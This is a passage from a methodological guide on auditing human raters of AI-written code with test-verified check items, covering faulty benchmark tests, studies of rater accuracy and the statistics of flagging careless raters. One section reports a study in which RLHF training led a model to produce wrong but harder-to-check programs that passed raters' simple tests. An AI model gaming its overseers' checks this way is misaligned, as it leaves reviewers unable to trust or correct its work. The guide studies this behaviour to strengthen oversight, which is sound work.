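One run is also not enough to establish whether a program like B is correct. If the lists contain words, their order in a set can change each time Python starts, because Python randomises where it stores text in a set. With two shared words, B returns the right order about half the time, so a single run could wrongly record it as correct. A program that fails 10% of the time still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing ten runs in a row. It takes 44 runs to reduce that chance to 1%.

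Unstable results can also come from the tests. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail correct code depending on the operating system or Python version. A program close to its time limit may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. A safe rule is to keep a pair only if the correct program passes every run and the other program returns a wrong result on the same test every time.

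### Making the pair look ordinary

A check item measures the wrong thing if the rater can find the right answer from the style of the code. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found this problem with AI judges. They took 310 competition problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and paired each existing correct solution with a failing program written by GPT-4. AI judges that could not run code chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

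Judges that had simply failed to understand the code would have scored around 50%, so something must have drawn them towards the wrong programs. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the two sources differed slightly in style and that the judges, which ran on OpenAI models, may have favoured writing that resembled their own. Human raters who like the way a chatbot presents its code could also score below 50% on such items, and a developer might think they were answering wrongly on purpose. If the correct programs had the style they liked, the same raters would score well without understanding the code.

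Taking both programs from the same model removes much of the difference between them. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did this within every list, and the programs in their hard lists averaged 0.93 in similarity, where 1 means identical. The developer can test for remaining clues by scoring simple rules, such as always choosing the longer program or always choosing the one with more comments. Each rule should score close to 50%. If the correct program is the longer one in 70% of the items, a rater who looks only at length will score 70%.

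Check items should have the same screen layout, instructions and pay as other tasks, and the correct program should appear on a randomly chosen side. Their topics and programming languages should match the rater's usual work. A single competition problem among requests for help with web pages would stand out even if its two programs were closely matched.

### What the test results allow a developer to conclude

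| Test results | What the developer knows | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| One program passes, the other fails | The passing program is the right answer to a question about correctness | Check item |
| Both pass | The tests show no difference in correctness | Ordinary preference pair |
| Both fail | Neither program is correct | Ordinary preference pair, or none |

The number of tests a program passes depends on how the test writer distributed them, so when both programs fail some tests, the one that passes more is not necessarily the right answer. If nine out of ten tests concern sorting and one concerns empty lists, a program that crashes on empty lists passes 90% of them and a program that never sorts may pass 10%, even though the user may care more about the crash.

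Some rating forms also let the rater call the two answers equal, or equally bad. When one program passes and the other fails, both of these ratings are wrong about correctness, but the developer still has to decide in advance how to score them. If they get no points, a rater who chooses them on hard items scores lower than one who guesses. If they get half a point, a rater who calls every pair equal scores 50%, the same as a rater who guesses.

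Raters who score one answer at a time need a different rule. If the instructions say that 4 or more means "the program works", then a 5 for a failing program is an error, and so is a 2 for a passing one. If the instructions don't define the scores this way, one rater's 5 may mean the same as another's 3. The developer can instead show the rater the passing and failing programs on different days and count how often the passing program gets the higher score, counting a tie as half.

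### Asking the question that the tests answer

Test results can serve as the answer key only when raters judge which program is correct, because a rater giving an overall preference may reasonably choose readable code that fails a test.

There is good evidence that experienced programmers care about things that tests leave out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, mainly because of poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the original problem. The AI systems date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after comments, so the figure does not measure what current systems can do.

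The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing where any of the changes came from. They accepted only 68% of them, and METR adjusted its main result to account for this. A maintainer's overall verdict would therefore make a weak answer key, like the researchers' labels in early projects.

The developer can avoid the mismatch by asking raters two questions about every coding task: which program does what the request specifies on all valid inputs, and which response they prefer. The developer checks only the correctness answer against test results, and the stated preference can go into the reward model's training data as usual. Ordinary tasks must include both questions too, or raters could identify the check items by the extra question. This takes raters more time, but it gives the developer separate correctness labels across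 the whole project.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a similar form in *BIGCODEARENA*. BigCodeArena is a public website where people send a programming request to two anonymous AI models, run the resulting programs in isolated environments and vote for the better one. Users could also rate correctness, efficiency, maintainability and other qualities separately. The site showed the results only after both programs had finished, so that users would not favour the faster model. It collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, of which 4,731 were suitable for ranking the models.

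Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to run code to judge it reliably. They did not compare human votes cast with and without running the programs, so their own evidence comes from AI judges. They asked 15 AI models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it. Thirteen of the 15 predicted more votes correctly when they had the results. GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The other two did worse, and one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The best judge matched only 66.2% of the votes when choosing among three options. Some of the remaining disagreement probably reflects differences in taste that running the code cannot resolve.

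Findeis and colleagues had a clearer standard, because in each of their pairs one program was known to be correct. When they let AI judges run code, accuracy rose from 31% to 71% for one judge and from 38% to 72% for another. The judges' tool could write its own tests but did not have the official ones, and both judges still chose wrongly in more than a quarter of the pairs. Developers who use AI-improvised tests to build an answer key should expect errors too. On simple coding tasks, where most judges were already right more than 97% of the time, running code lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

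Developers must decide whether raters may run the programs, and apply the same rule to check items and ordinary tasks. Raters who can run code need to think of an input that exposes the bug. Otherwise they have to find it by reading the code, and even careful people often fail to do that.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A set of tests sorts programs into right and wrong, and a developer can measure how well it does so. *AetherCode* (2025) defines two rates for this purpose:

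true positive rate = correct programs that pass / all correct programs

true negative rate = wrong programs that fail / all wrong programs

To calculate the rates at which tests accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones, the developer needs programs whose correctness it knows from another source. *CodeContests+* (2025) used 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each competition problem, relying on the verdicts already recorded with them. Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems for which both rates were above 0.9.

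Many public test sets would fall short of that standard. In a comparison on 2,000 problems, *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that the tests in CodeContests, a large public collection, accepted 98.96% of correct programs but rejected only 76.33% of wrong ones. The tests in TACO, another collection, accepted 96.46% of correct programs and rejected 83.70% of wrong ones.

The effect on an answer key depends on how many of the generated programs are correct. Suppose a developer runs the CodeContests tests on 1,000 programs, half of them correct. About 495 correct programs and 118 wrong ones pass, so 19% of the passing programs are wrong. If the problems are harder and only 200 of the 1,000 programs are correct, 198 correct programs and 189 wrong ones pass, so nearly half of the passing programs are wrong. Hard items therefore need the most thorough tests.

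HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per task when Liu and colleagues examined it in 2023. They raised the average to 764 with EvalPlus, a system that uses ChatGPT to generate tricky inputs, makes many variations of them, and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution. The share of tasks that models appeared to solve fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts they had. *Codehacks* (2025) cites another study in which randomly generated tests exposed wrongly accepted programs for 43.1% of 939 competition problems.

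*Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, describes a method that a developer could adopt to create tests. A language model first turns the rules of a problem into a program that recognises valid inputs. The model then writes a second program that generates typical inputs, extreme ones (such as the smallest and largest allowed) and complicated ones meant to expose errors. Finally, a trusted solution calculates the correct output for every valid input. With the best-performing model, the resulting inputs exposed 93% of wrong programs in tests of the method. Large inputs also matter because a slow program may work on small inputs but run out of time on large ones. If a program must be fast enough to count as correct, the request has to state the time limit.

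### Tests that reject correct programs

Other tests are too strict. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives the example of a task that requires dividing one number by another with an error of at most 0.001. A correct program that printed ten decimal places failed TACO's tests because they compared its output with the expected text character by character. A comparison that allowed the 0.001 error would have accepted it.

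Strict tests are also common in benchmarks built from real software projects, because programmers write tests for their own solution, not every solution that would work. In one task that OpenAI examined, the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct program that used any other name failed. In another task, the description covered one fault in a function, but the tests checked that three were fixed.

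Expected outputs can also be wrong. Where no trusted solution exists, a developer might run several AI-written programs and accept the most common output. *X-Coder* (2026) tested this with eight programs per task, and 5.27% of the resulting outputs were wrong. One wrong output is enough to fail a correct program. If the errors were independent, 66% of test sets with 20 outputs would contain at least one, but the true share is probably much lower because errors tend to cluster on hard problems. Trusted solutions can contain mistakes too, as Liu and colleagues found in some of HumanEval's reference programs.

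OpenAI published the results of an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The benchmark has 500 tasks, which three experts each had reviewed before its release. The audit covered 138 of them (27.6%), chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks:

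| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

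At the time, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had developed. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

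*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Despite its title, this figure is lower than OpenAI's, but it leaves out weak tests, which OpenAI counted as a fault. A task with weak tests is solvable, but an incomplete solution may also pass. In the OpenAI audit, engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

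These figures come from large repairs to real software, and short functions are easier to test. But expert review had not removed the faults from SWE-bench Verified, so a developer should check a published benchmark before using it as an answer key.

### How a wrong key changes a rater's score

Let a be the probability that a rater chooses the program that really is correct, and let m be the share of check items on which the key gives the wrong program as the right answer. The rater can agree with the key in two ways. Either both are right, with probability a(1 − m), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)m. The rater's observed accuracy is therefore

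a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m

If a rater is right 85% of the time and the key has 10% errors, their expected agreement is 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78. The key's errors lower the rater's score by seven percentage points, which may be enough to bring a careful person under suspicion.

| True accuracy a | m = 0.05 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
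| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The formula has the same form as the one for flipped labels, with errors in the key replacing errors in the labels. Guessers still score 50% and the best raters lose the most, so a faulty key makes good and bad raters harder to tell apart. A developer with a reliable estimate of m can recover a using a = (observed accuracy − m) / (1 − 2m).

Many faulty tests lower observed accuracy only half as much as a reversed key does. The key is reversed only when the program that passed is wrong and the one that failed is correct. If the tests are just too weak, both programs may be wrong, and if they are just too strict, both may be correct. The item then has no right answer, and a rater will agree with the key about half the time. If a share v of the items is like this and the rater is right on a share a of the others, observed accuracy is a(1 − v) + v/2. With v = 0.1,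 a rater who is right 85% of the time scores 81.5%. Wrong expected outputs are more dangerous because they can reverse the key, by failing a correct program and passing one that contains the same mistake.

Both formulas assume that raters' mistakes are independent of errors in the key. This may not hold when the tests are weak. A rater may miss the same bug that the tests missed, agree with the faulty key, and score higher than the formula predicts.

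### Auditing the items that the best raters fail

OpenAI found many faulty tests by looking at tasks that a strong model kept failing. A developer can find faulty check items the same way, by looking for items on which most of the raters who do best on the other check items contradict the answer key.

If five raters, each right 90% of the time, judge the same item and err independently, at least four of them will contradict a correct key about once in 2,200 items and a reversed key 92% of the time. Even when only one key in twenty is reversed, an item that at least four of the five raters fail almost certainly has a faulty key.

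In practice the evidence is weaker, because good raters can all miss the same subtle bug. Most people who don't know how Python sets work would choose program B in the example above for the same reason. The developer should therefore investigate the disagreement rather than reverse the key by majority vote. An engineer can look for an input on which the supposedly correct program fails, or for a reasonable reading of the request under which the other program is right. If the engineer finds either, the developer should remove the item and recalculate the score of everyone who saw it. Otherwise, the item is hard but sound and can stay. Removing every item that good raters fail would leave only easy ones, and the key would merely reflect what those raters already believed.

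This kind of audit is good at finding answer keys that careful raters can see are wrong. It rarely finds bugs that both the raters and the tests missed, because no rater disagrees with the key. To find those, the developer can take a random sample of items that raters passed and run the programs on new inputs.

### Check items outside programming

The same approach works wherever a program can establish part of the answer. In mathematics, a program can compare the final result with a known one, though a correct result does not prove that the reasoning was sound. It can check formatting rules, such as a limit of 100 words or a table with exactly four columns. It can also confirm that a quotation appears in its source, but not that the answer uses it fairly.

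For factual answers, the developer can plant the errors. Findeis and colleagues had an AI model write two long answers to each question, then inserted false statements into one by hand. Three human annotators compared the answers, and when they did not call a pair equal, they chose the answer without the inserted errors 76.83% of the time on average. The researchers also paired wrong answers by GPT-4o with reference solutions to 116 school-level mathematics problems. Because they had selected problems that the model could not solve, they separately checked whether the problems were valid.

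## How often careful raters misjudge code

Suppose a rater picks the right program in 65% of the check items. The developer cannot tell whether that is a poor result without knowing how often a careful person would have picked it. Let a be the accuracy of careful raters on the same items. A rater who judges a share η of the items with that accuracy and tosses a coin for the rest can expect a score of

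s = ηa + (1 − η)/2

Solving for the care rate gives η = (s − ½) / (a − ½).

| Accuracy of careful raters on the items | Care rate implied by a score of 65% |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.85 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 60% |
| 0.65 | 100% |

A rater who scores 65% may be guessing on two thirds of the items, or may be less skilled and never guess. The formula assumes that the rater is as skilled as the careful raters. Published accuracies for people who were trying range from barely above chance to almost 90%, so a developer cannot simply adopt one of them.

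### Ten students judging one program at a time

The most detailed measurement comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 20 people experienced in Python, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and had each judge ten programs as a trial. They kept ten people, dropping those whose verdicts read like ChatGPT's and those who were very careless, for instance by testing a program with input in the wrong format and then declaring the program wrong.

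In the main study, a student saw a competition problem from APPS and one AI-written program, and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. The students could write their own tests and run the program, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot. The answer key came from the APPS tests, an average of 34 per problem.

A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence, the amounts were $4 and $2. Someone who is right with probability p therefore earns an average of 1 + 8p by claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p by claiming 75%, so claiming full confidence pays more whenever p is above 1/6. Even a guesser would earn the most by claiming certainty, so the students' stated confidence means little, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating it as a probability. The scheme also rewarded care only modestly. A guesser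 who always claimed certainty would have averaged $5 a program, compared with $6.50 for someone who was right 69% of the time.

The students misjudged 31.3% of the original model's programs, and 45.7% after Wen and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent an average of 540 seconds on each of the original model's programs and 558 on each of the trained model's, so the extra errors did not come from spending less time. Nine of the ten students did worse on the trained model's programs. With so few people, the size of the change is uncertain, and its p-value of 0.049 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

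The students' method of checking helps explain the result. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore used the two easiest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human approval, and rewarded the model whenever its program passed both. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students thought of, and were also harder to read, with more nested conditions and fewer separate functions. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

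Careful people also tend to miss the same bugs. Two students' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 means that they always match and 0 that they are unrelated. A student's verdict and the test results had a correlation of only 0.49. If the students had erred independently, their verdicts would have had a correlation of about 0.24 (0.49²). A majority vote among several careful raters would therefore correct fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

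Some of the students' 31.3% error rate may come from mistakes in the answer key, the APPS tests. If the tests gave the wrong verdict on 10% of the programs, a figure used only for illustration, correcting for those mistakes would raise the students' accuracy from 68.7% to about 73%.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. In the programming experiment, the software cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with so little room might learn to write dense code, which people find harder to check.

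When the critics reran one of the question-answering experiments with the full texts, a newer model and changed instructions, the model became more accurate instead of merely more convincing. The critics did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human judgements. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off texts explained most of the effect in programming.

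The original researchers replied that they had deliberately included flawed rewards in their design and that popular training software often cuts texts short. They said they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, but conceded that people could reasonably disagree about where unintended deception begins.

The dispute is about whether ordinary training would produce such misleading programs, and neither side questions the students' verdicts. The 31.3% error rate is for programs written before the disputed stage of training. The 45.7% rate is still a valid measure of how often the same students misjudged a second set of programs, however the model came to write them. But a developer can't conclude from it that further training will make its own model's programs harder to judge by a similar amount.

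### Pairs, search results and assertions

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately developers could pick the correct program from a pair. In each of the 660 pairs, one program passed an extended set of tests and the other failed. The 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience, took an average of 6.8 minutes per pair. Three developers judged each pair, and their majority verdict scored 84.9%, with half a point for undecided pairs.

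In the study, the majority of developers chose the right program in 75.5% of pairs and the wrong one in 5.7%. The other 18.8% of pairs were undecided. So when careful raters miss a bug and are allowed to call two programs equal, they often do so, and they fairly rarely choose the broken program. None of the developers reported low confidence in their verdicts on correctness.

A developer who tests one rater at a time needs to know how accurate one person is, and that figure is probably lower than the three raters' majority score of 84.9%. If the three erred independently, individual accuracy of about 75% would have been enough to produce that score. If they tended to make the same mistakes, as Wen and colleagues' students did, individual accuracy was closer to the majority's. The style of the code may also have given raters a clue, because people wrote the correct programs and AI models wrote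 the faulty ones.

The same developers scored 74.9% when they judged which of two programs was faster and 59.7% when they judged which was more secure. They called the two programs equally secure in nearly three quarters of the security pairs. Even careful generalist programmers are therefore a poor source of standards for security items.

People did better on a simpler task in *CoSQA+* (2024), where they decided whether a piece of code answered a search query. Without running test programs, they matched a test-verified answer key 89.1% of the time.

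Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program, for example that a list is in order. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident about both. Poor plain-language explanations made them more confident but cut their odds of judging correctly by 42%. Chatbots usually explain their code, so if raters' ordinary tasks include such explanations, the items used to check raters should too.

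| Source | What people judged | Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Whether a program was correct, original model | 10 minutes, could run code | 68.7% |
| Wen and colleagues | Whether a program was correct, trained model | 10 minutes, could run code | 54.3% |
| Liu, Nguyen and colleagues | Which of two programs was correct | 6.8 minutes on average, majority of three | 84.9% |
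| *CoSQA+* | Whether code answered a search query | No test programs | 89.1% |
| Kaufman | Whether an assertion was correct | Correct assertions | 74% |
| Kaufman | Whether an assertion was correct | Incorrect assertions | 49% |

### Planted bugs and help from AI

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tested its contractors on subtle bugs that other contractors had added to AI-written code. Those adding the bugs were asked to make each one hard enough to find that an AI critic, a model that comments on faults in code, missed it in at least one of three attempts. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the AI critics of the time did.

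The researchers gave three main reasons, starting with the most important: the contractors wrote short reviews, they did not know some of the code libraries, and some bugs were hard to find. The planted bugs were also harder to find than the ones raters had reported in ordinary work. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because somebody had already noticed every ordinary bug in the sample.

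Another experiment in the same project in effect used check items. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution to a hard competition problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running either. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder. Comments from an AI critic did not help them significantly.

AI help was more useful in ordinary reviews, where contractors found more of the serious problems when they had a critic's comments. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone. Contractors also rechecked ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. With a critique, they found a serious problem in 24% of the answers, compared with 6% in a separate test without critiques. But the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and most of the answers were not code, so the difference does not measure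 how much a critique improves a person's judgement.

AI reviewers have since improved considerably. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer's five main comments covered 47.7% of known bugs when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 71.9% when it ran on Claude Opus 5. With the newer model, it found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting a code change and 64.2% of those they had noticed only afterwards. Raters allowed to consult such a tool could do much better than the contractors of 2024, although these detection rates do not count false alarms, and the AI reviewers struggled more with large industrial projects.

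*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. In one task, the program handled refunds wrongly, and rerunning the supplied example might not have shown this. Some people failed to deal with a defect even after seeing evidence of it. No figure in the table isolates the effect of running code, because the studies also differ in their tasks, time limits and participants.

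### Setting the standard with a reference panel

A developer can measure *a* for its own project by asking a reference panel, a group of people it trusts, to judge the same check items. The panel could be its own engineers, or raters whose earlier work an engineer has examined in detail. The developer should not select people for their high scores on these items, because some of those scores would be partly luck and the resulting standard would be too high for anyone else.

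The panel needs the same time limit, tools, AI assistance, instructions and answer options as the raters. If panel members can run code for 20 minutes and raters have five minutes to read it, the panel's accuracy is a poor measure of what a careful rater could achieve. Panel members should also see the check items unmarked among ordinary tasks, because people may take more care when they know an item is a test. The panel and the raters should have similar experience with the form, since practice may improve accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people checked the agents' work better in the second round of the study than in the first.

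The developer then compares each panel member's answers with the test results, because agreement within the panel is not enough to show that the answers are right. Zhuo and colleagues had two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, run and re-judge the programs from 470 conversations on their website. The two agreed with each other 83.2% of the time and with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. But the programmers and voters were stating preferences, so these figures do not measure how often they could tell whether code was correct.

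One average for the whole panel would hide large differences between items, so the developer should record accuracy separately for each level of difficulty and each programming language. Difficulty can be estimated from the share of AI-written solutions that fail the tests or from disagreement between raters. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) used disagreement to identify bug fixes that were hard to judge, and found that annotators also spent longer on those fixes.

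Producing these separate figures takes a lot of work. Four languages and three levels of difficulty make 12 groups of items. If ten people each judge 20 items in every group, the developer gets 200 verdicts per group and 2,400 in all, which take 400 hours at ten minutes each. If the panel is right 70% of the time in a group, the standard error for that group would be about three percentage points if every verdict were independent, and larger in practice because some items are harder than others. A small project would do better to combine the less common languages than to base a standard on a handful of verdicts.

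The developer can also use the panel's results to choose items. If panel members score 54% on a group of items, as the students did on the trained model's programs, a careful rater will score about the same as a guesser. Those items are nearly useless for detecting carelessness, and the developer should check whether their answer key is right.

### Why raw scores do not compare raters

Suppose two raters are exactly as good as the panel and each judges 100 check items, but one works mostly on easy Python tasks and the other mostly on hard Rust tasks. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

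| Items | Panel accuracy | First rater's items | Second rater's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Python | 92% | 60 | 10 |
| Hard Python | 70% | 20 | 20 |
| Easy Rust | 85% | 10 | 20 |
| Hard Rust | 60% | 10 | 50 |
| Expected score | | 83.7% | 70.2% |

With a pass mark of 75%, the first rater would almost never fail and the second would fail more than 80% of the time, although they are equally good. A fairer method is to subtract each rater's expected score from their actual score. If the first rater scored 80% and the second 74%, the first would be 3.7 points below the panel's standard and the second 3.8 points above it. When there are few panel verdicts, statistical models can estimate the difficulty of items from the raters' own answers.

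When raters judge one program at a time, their overall accuracy also depends on the proportion of programs that are correct. With Kaufman's accuracies on correct and incorrect assertions, a programmer would score 69% on average if 80% of the assertions were correct, and 54% if 20% were. The panel's accuracy therefore needs to be recorded separately for correct and incorrect programs.

### When the model being rated changes

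A rater's accuracy can fall because the programs have changed, even if the rater is as skilled as before. Suppose an old model writes 100 wrong programs, 80 with obvious bugs and 20 with subtle ones, and a rater recognises 95% of the obvious bugs and half of the subtle ones. The rater catches 86 of the 100. A better model answers the same requests and writes only 20 programs with obvious bugs, but still writes 20 with subtle ones. The same rater now catches 29 of the 40 wrong programs, or 72.5%, a drop of 13.5 percentage points.

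Training can add to this effect if it rewards programs for passing the kind of check that people make, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also trained a version of the model that earned a reward only for passing all the official tests. Its programs were correct more often, and the rate at which students accepted wrong programs rose much less than it had with the two-test reward.

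A standard therefore applies only to programs like those the panel judged. When a new model supplies the programs, the panel has to judge a sample of them before the developer compares raters with the panel again. Keeping a few older items helps to show what has changed. If raters do as well as before on the old items but worse on the new ones, the new programs are probably harder to judge. If their scores fall on both, the cause is more likely to be the raters or their working conditions. An upgraded AI assistant could raise raters' scores on both sets, and the panel would then need to judge the items again with the same assistant.

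## Testing one rater: how many checks, and where to draw the line

A careful rater will sometimes score below the reference panel's standard through bad luck, and a rater who guesses half the time will sometimes reach it. Using more check items makes both errors less likely, but every item takes up paid working time. The developer must choose how many items to use and how low a score must be for the rater to be flagged.

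### Checking a rater against an expert

*How Humans Help LLMs* works out how many checks a developer needs when it has no answer key and an expert judges a sample of the rater's preference pairs again. For a rater with care rate η, the probability that the rater and the expert choose the same answer is

P(agreement) = (1 + cη) / 2

The number of agreements in n pairs then follows a binomial distribution, the one that describes how often a weighted coin lands heads in n tosses. The quantity c measures how clear-cut the pairs are. For a single pair it is

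c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

where p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A and q is the probability that the expert does. The developer uses the average over all pairs. If everyone always prefers A, c is 1. If careful people split evenly, c is 0 and agreement with the expert carries no information about the rater's attention. With p and q both at 0.72, c is about 0.2.

The paper gives the example of a company that wants raters to pay full attention to 95% of pairs and penalises those who fall to 80%. It then calculates the lowest possible total error, meaning the chance of passing a careless rater plus the chance of failing a careful one. For three public datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), getting this total down to a reasonable level required inspecting between 100 and 500 pairs per rater. A fourth dataset, from Skywork, required far fewer because most of its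 pairs have a clear winner.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that a good rater attends to every pair and that the inspector knows what share of people would prefer each answer. The researchers estimated those shares from reward models or existing scores, but no expert would know them in such detail. Even under these assumptions, a weekly assessment of someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week would require inspecting a few hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts label the data themselves.

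Its alternative is to show the rater some pairs twice and count how often the two choices match. The expected match rate is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ is the share of carefully judged pairs on which the rater's second choice is still a coin toss. In simulations with small values of δ, this method needed fewer checks than comparing the rater with an expert, especially where most pairs were close. The main simulations of payment schemes set δ at 0.02. But in the study of AI memory described earlier, people chose the same side in only 68% of repeated comparisons, which would put δ at 0.64 if they were careful throughout. The method would also miss a rater who always picks the longer answer, because the two choices would always match.

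### What an answer key changes

When the answer key comes from tests, it always marks the working program as better, so q is 1. If careful raters choose that program with probability a, the formula for c reduces to 2a − 1. A perfectly skilled rater has c = 1 and makes errors only when guessing. With η = 0.8, this rater guesses on 20% of the items and gets half of those wrong, an error rate of 10%. The chance of no errors in 29 items is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so 29 items have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error.

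If the standard is perfect attention, one error shows that the rater fell short. A standard of 95% attention is harder to test, because a perfectly skilled rater who just meets it errs on 2.5% of items and so has a 52% chance of making at least one error in 29 items.

The next table compares full attention with η = 0.8 for several values of c. The last column gives the approximate number of items needed to keep the risk of either mistake at 5%. In the top row, a fully attentive rater cannot fail.

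| Kind of item | c | Agreement at full attention | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, perfect skill | 1 | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| Answer key, careful raters 85% right | 0.7 | 85% | 78% | 330 |
| Expert who agrees with careful raters 73% of the time | 0.46 | 73% | 68.4% | 1,100 |
| Expert, mostly close pairs | 0.2 | 60% | 58% | 6,500 |

The third row assumes that careful raters would agree with an expert as often as researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with one another. The lower rows exceed the 100 to 500 pairs in *How Humans Help LLMs* because they use only the overall agreement rate. That paper's best-case calculation also uses each pair's preference probability, so it can give more weight to disagreements on clear pairs.

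A key helps even when raters are far from perfect. If careful raters are right 72% of the time, replacing an equally fallible expert with a correct key raises c from 0.19 to 0.44. The number of items needed is roughly proportional to 1/c², so the developer needs about a fifth as many. But even when careful raters are right 85% of the time, as in the second row of the table, a test of a few dozen items can't detect that someone guesses on a fifth of them; it can only detect much worse carelessness.

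Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend "a few tens or up to a hundred" check items. They conclude that the items should have answers that are certain and the same format as the rest of the work. They had no program to settle the answers, so they used the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. Because some answers in the key could still be wrong, they suggest that experts review the selected pairs.

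The researchers also tested two kinds of check item on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some items were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear answer, and others contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. People who passed every check and people who failed at least one differed more in accuracy on the remaining work when the checks looked ordinary. An instruction to pick the first option is easy to spot and only tests whether someone is reading.

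### Forty items and a line at 28

Suppose the panel has established that careful raters are right on 85% of a project's check items. A rater who guesses on half the items and is as accurate as a careful rater on the rest will be right on 67.5% (half of 85% plus half of 50%). The developer gives each rater 40 items and flags anyone who gets 28 or fewer right.

The chance of a flag is the binomial probability of every score from 0 to 28, added together:

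P(flag) = Σ C(40, k) · sᵏ · (1 − s)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 28

Here, s is the rater's true accuracy, and C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 items the rater gets right. The sum is 1.2% for the careful rater and 69% for the half-guessing rater. Moving the line by one or two items changes both figures considerably.

| Flag at or below | Careful rater (85%) | Half-guessing rater (67.5%) | Rater who always guesses (50%) |
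|---|---|---|---|
| 26 of 40 | 0.1% | 43% | 98% |
| 27 of 40 | 0.4% | 56% | 99% |
| 28 of 40 | 1.2% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 29 of 40 | 3.0% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 30 of 40 | 6.7% | 88% | over 99.9% |

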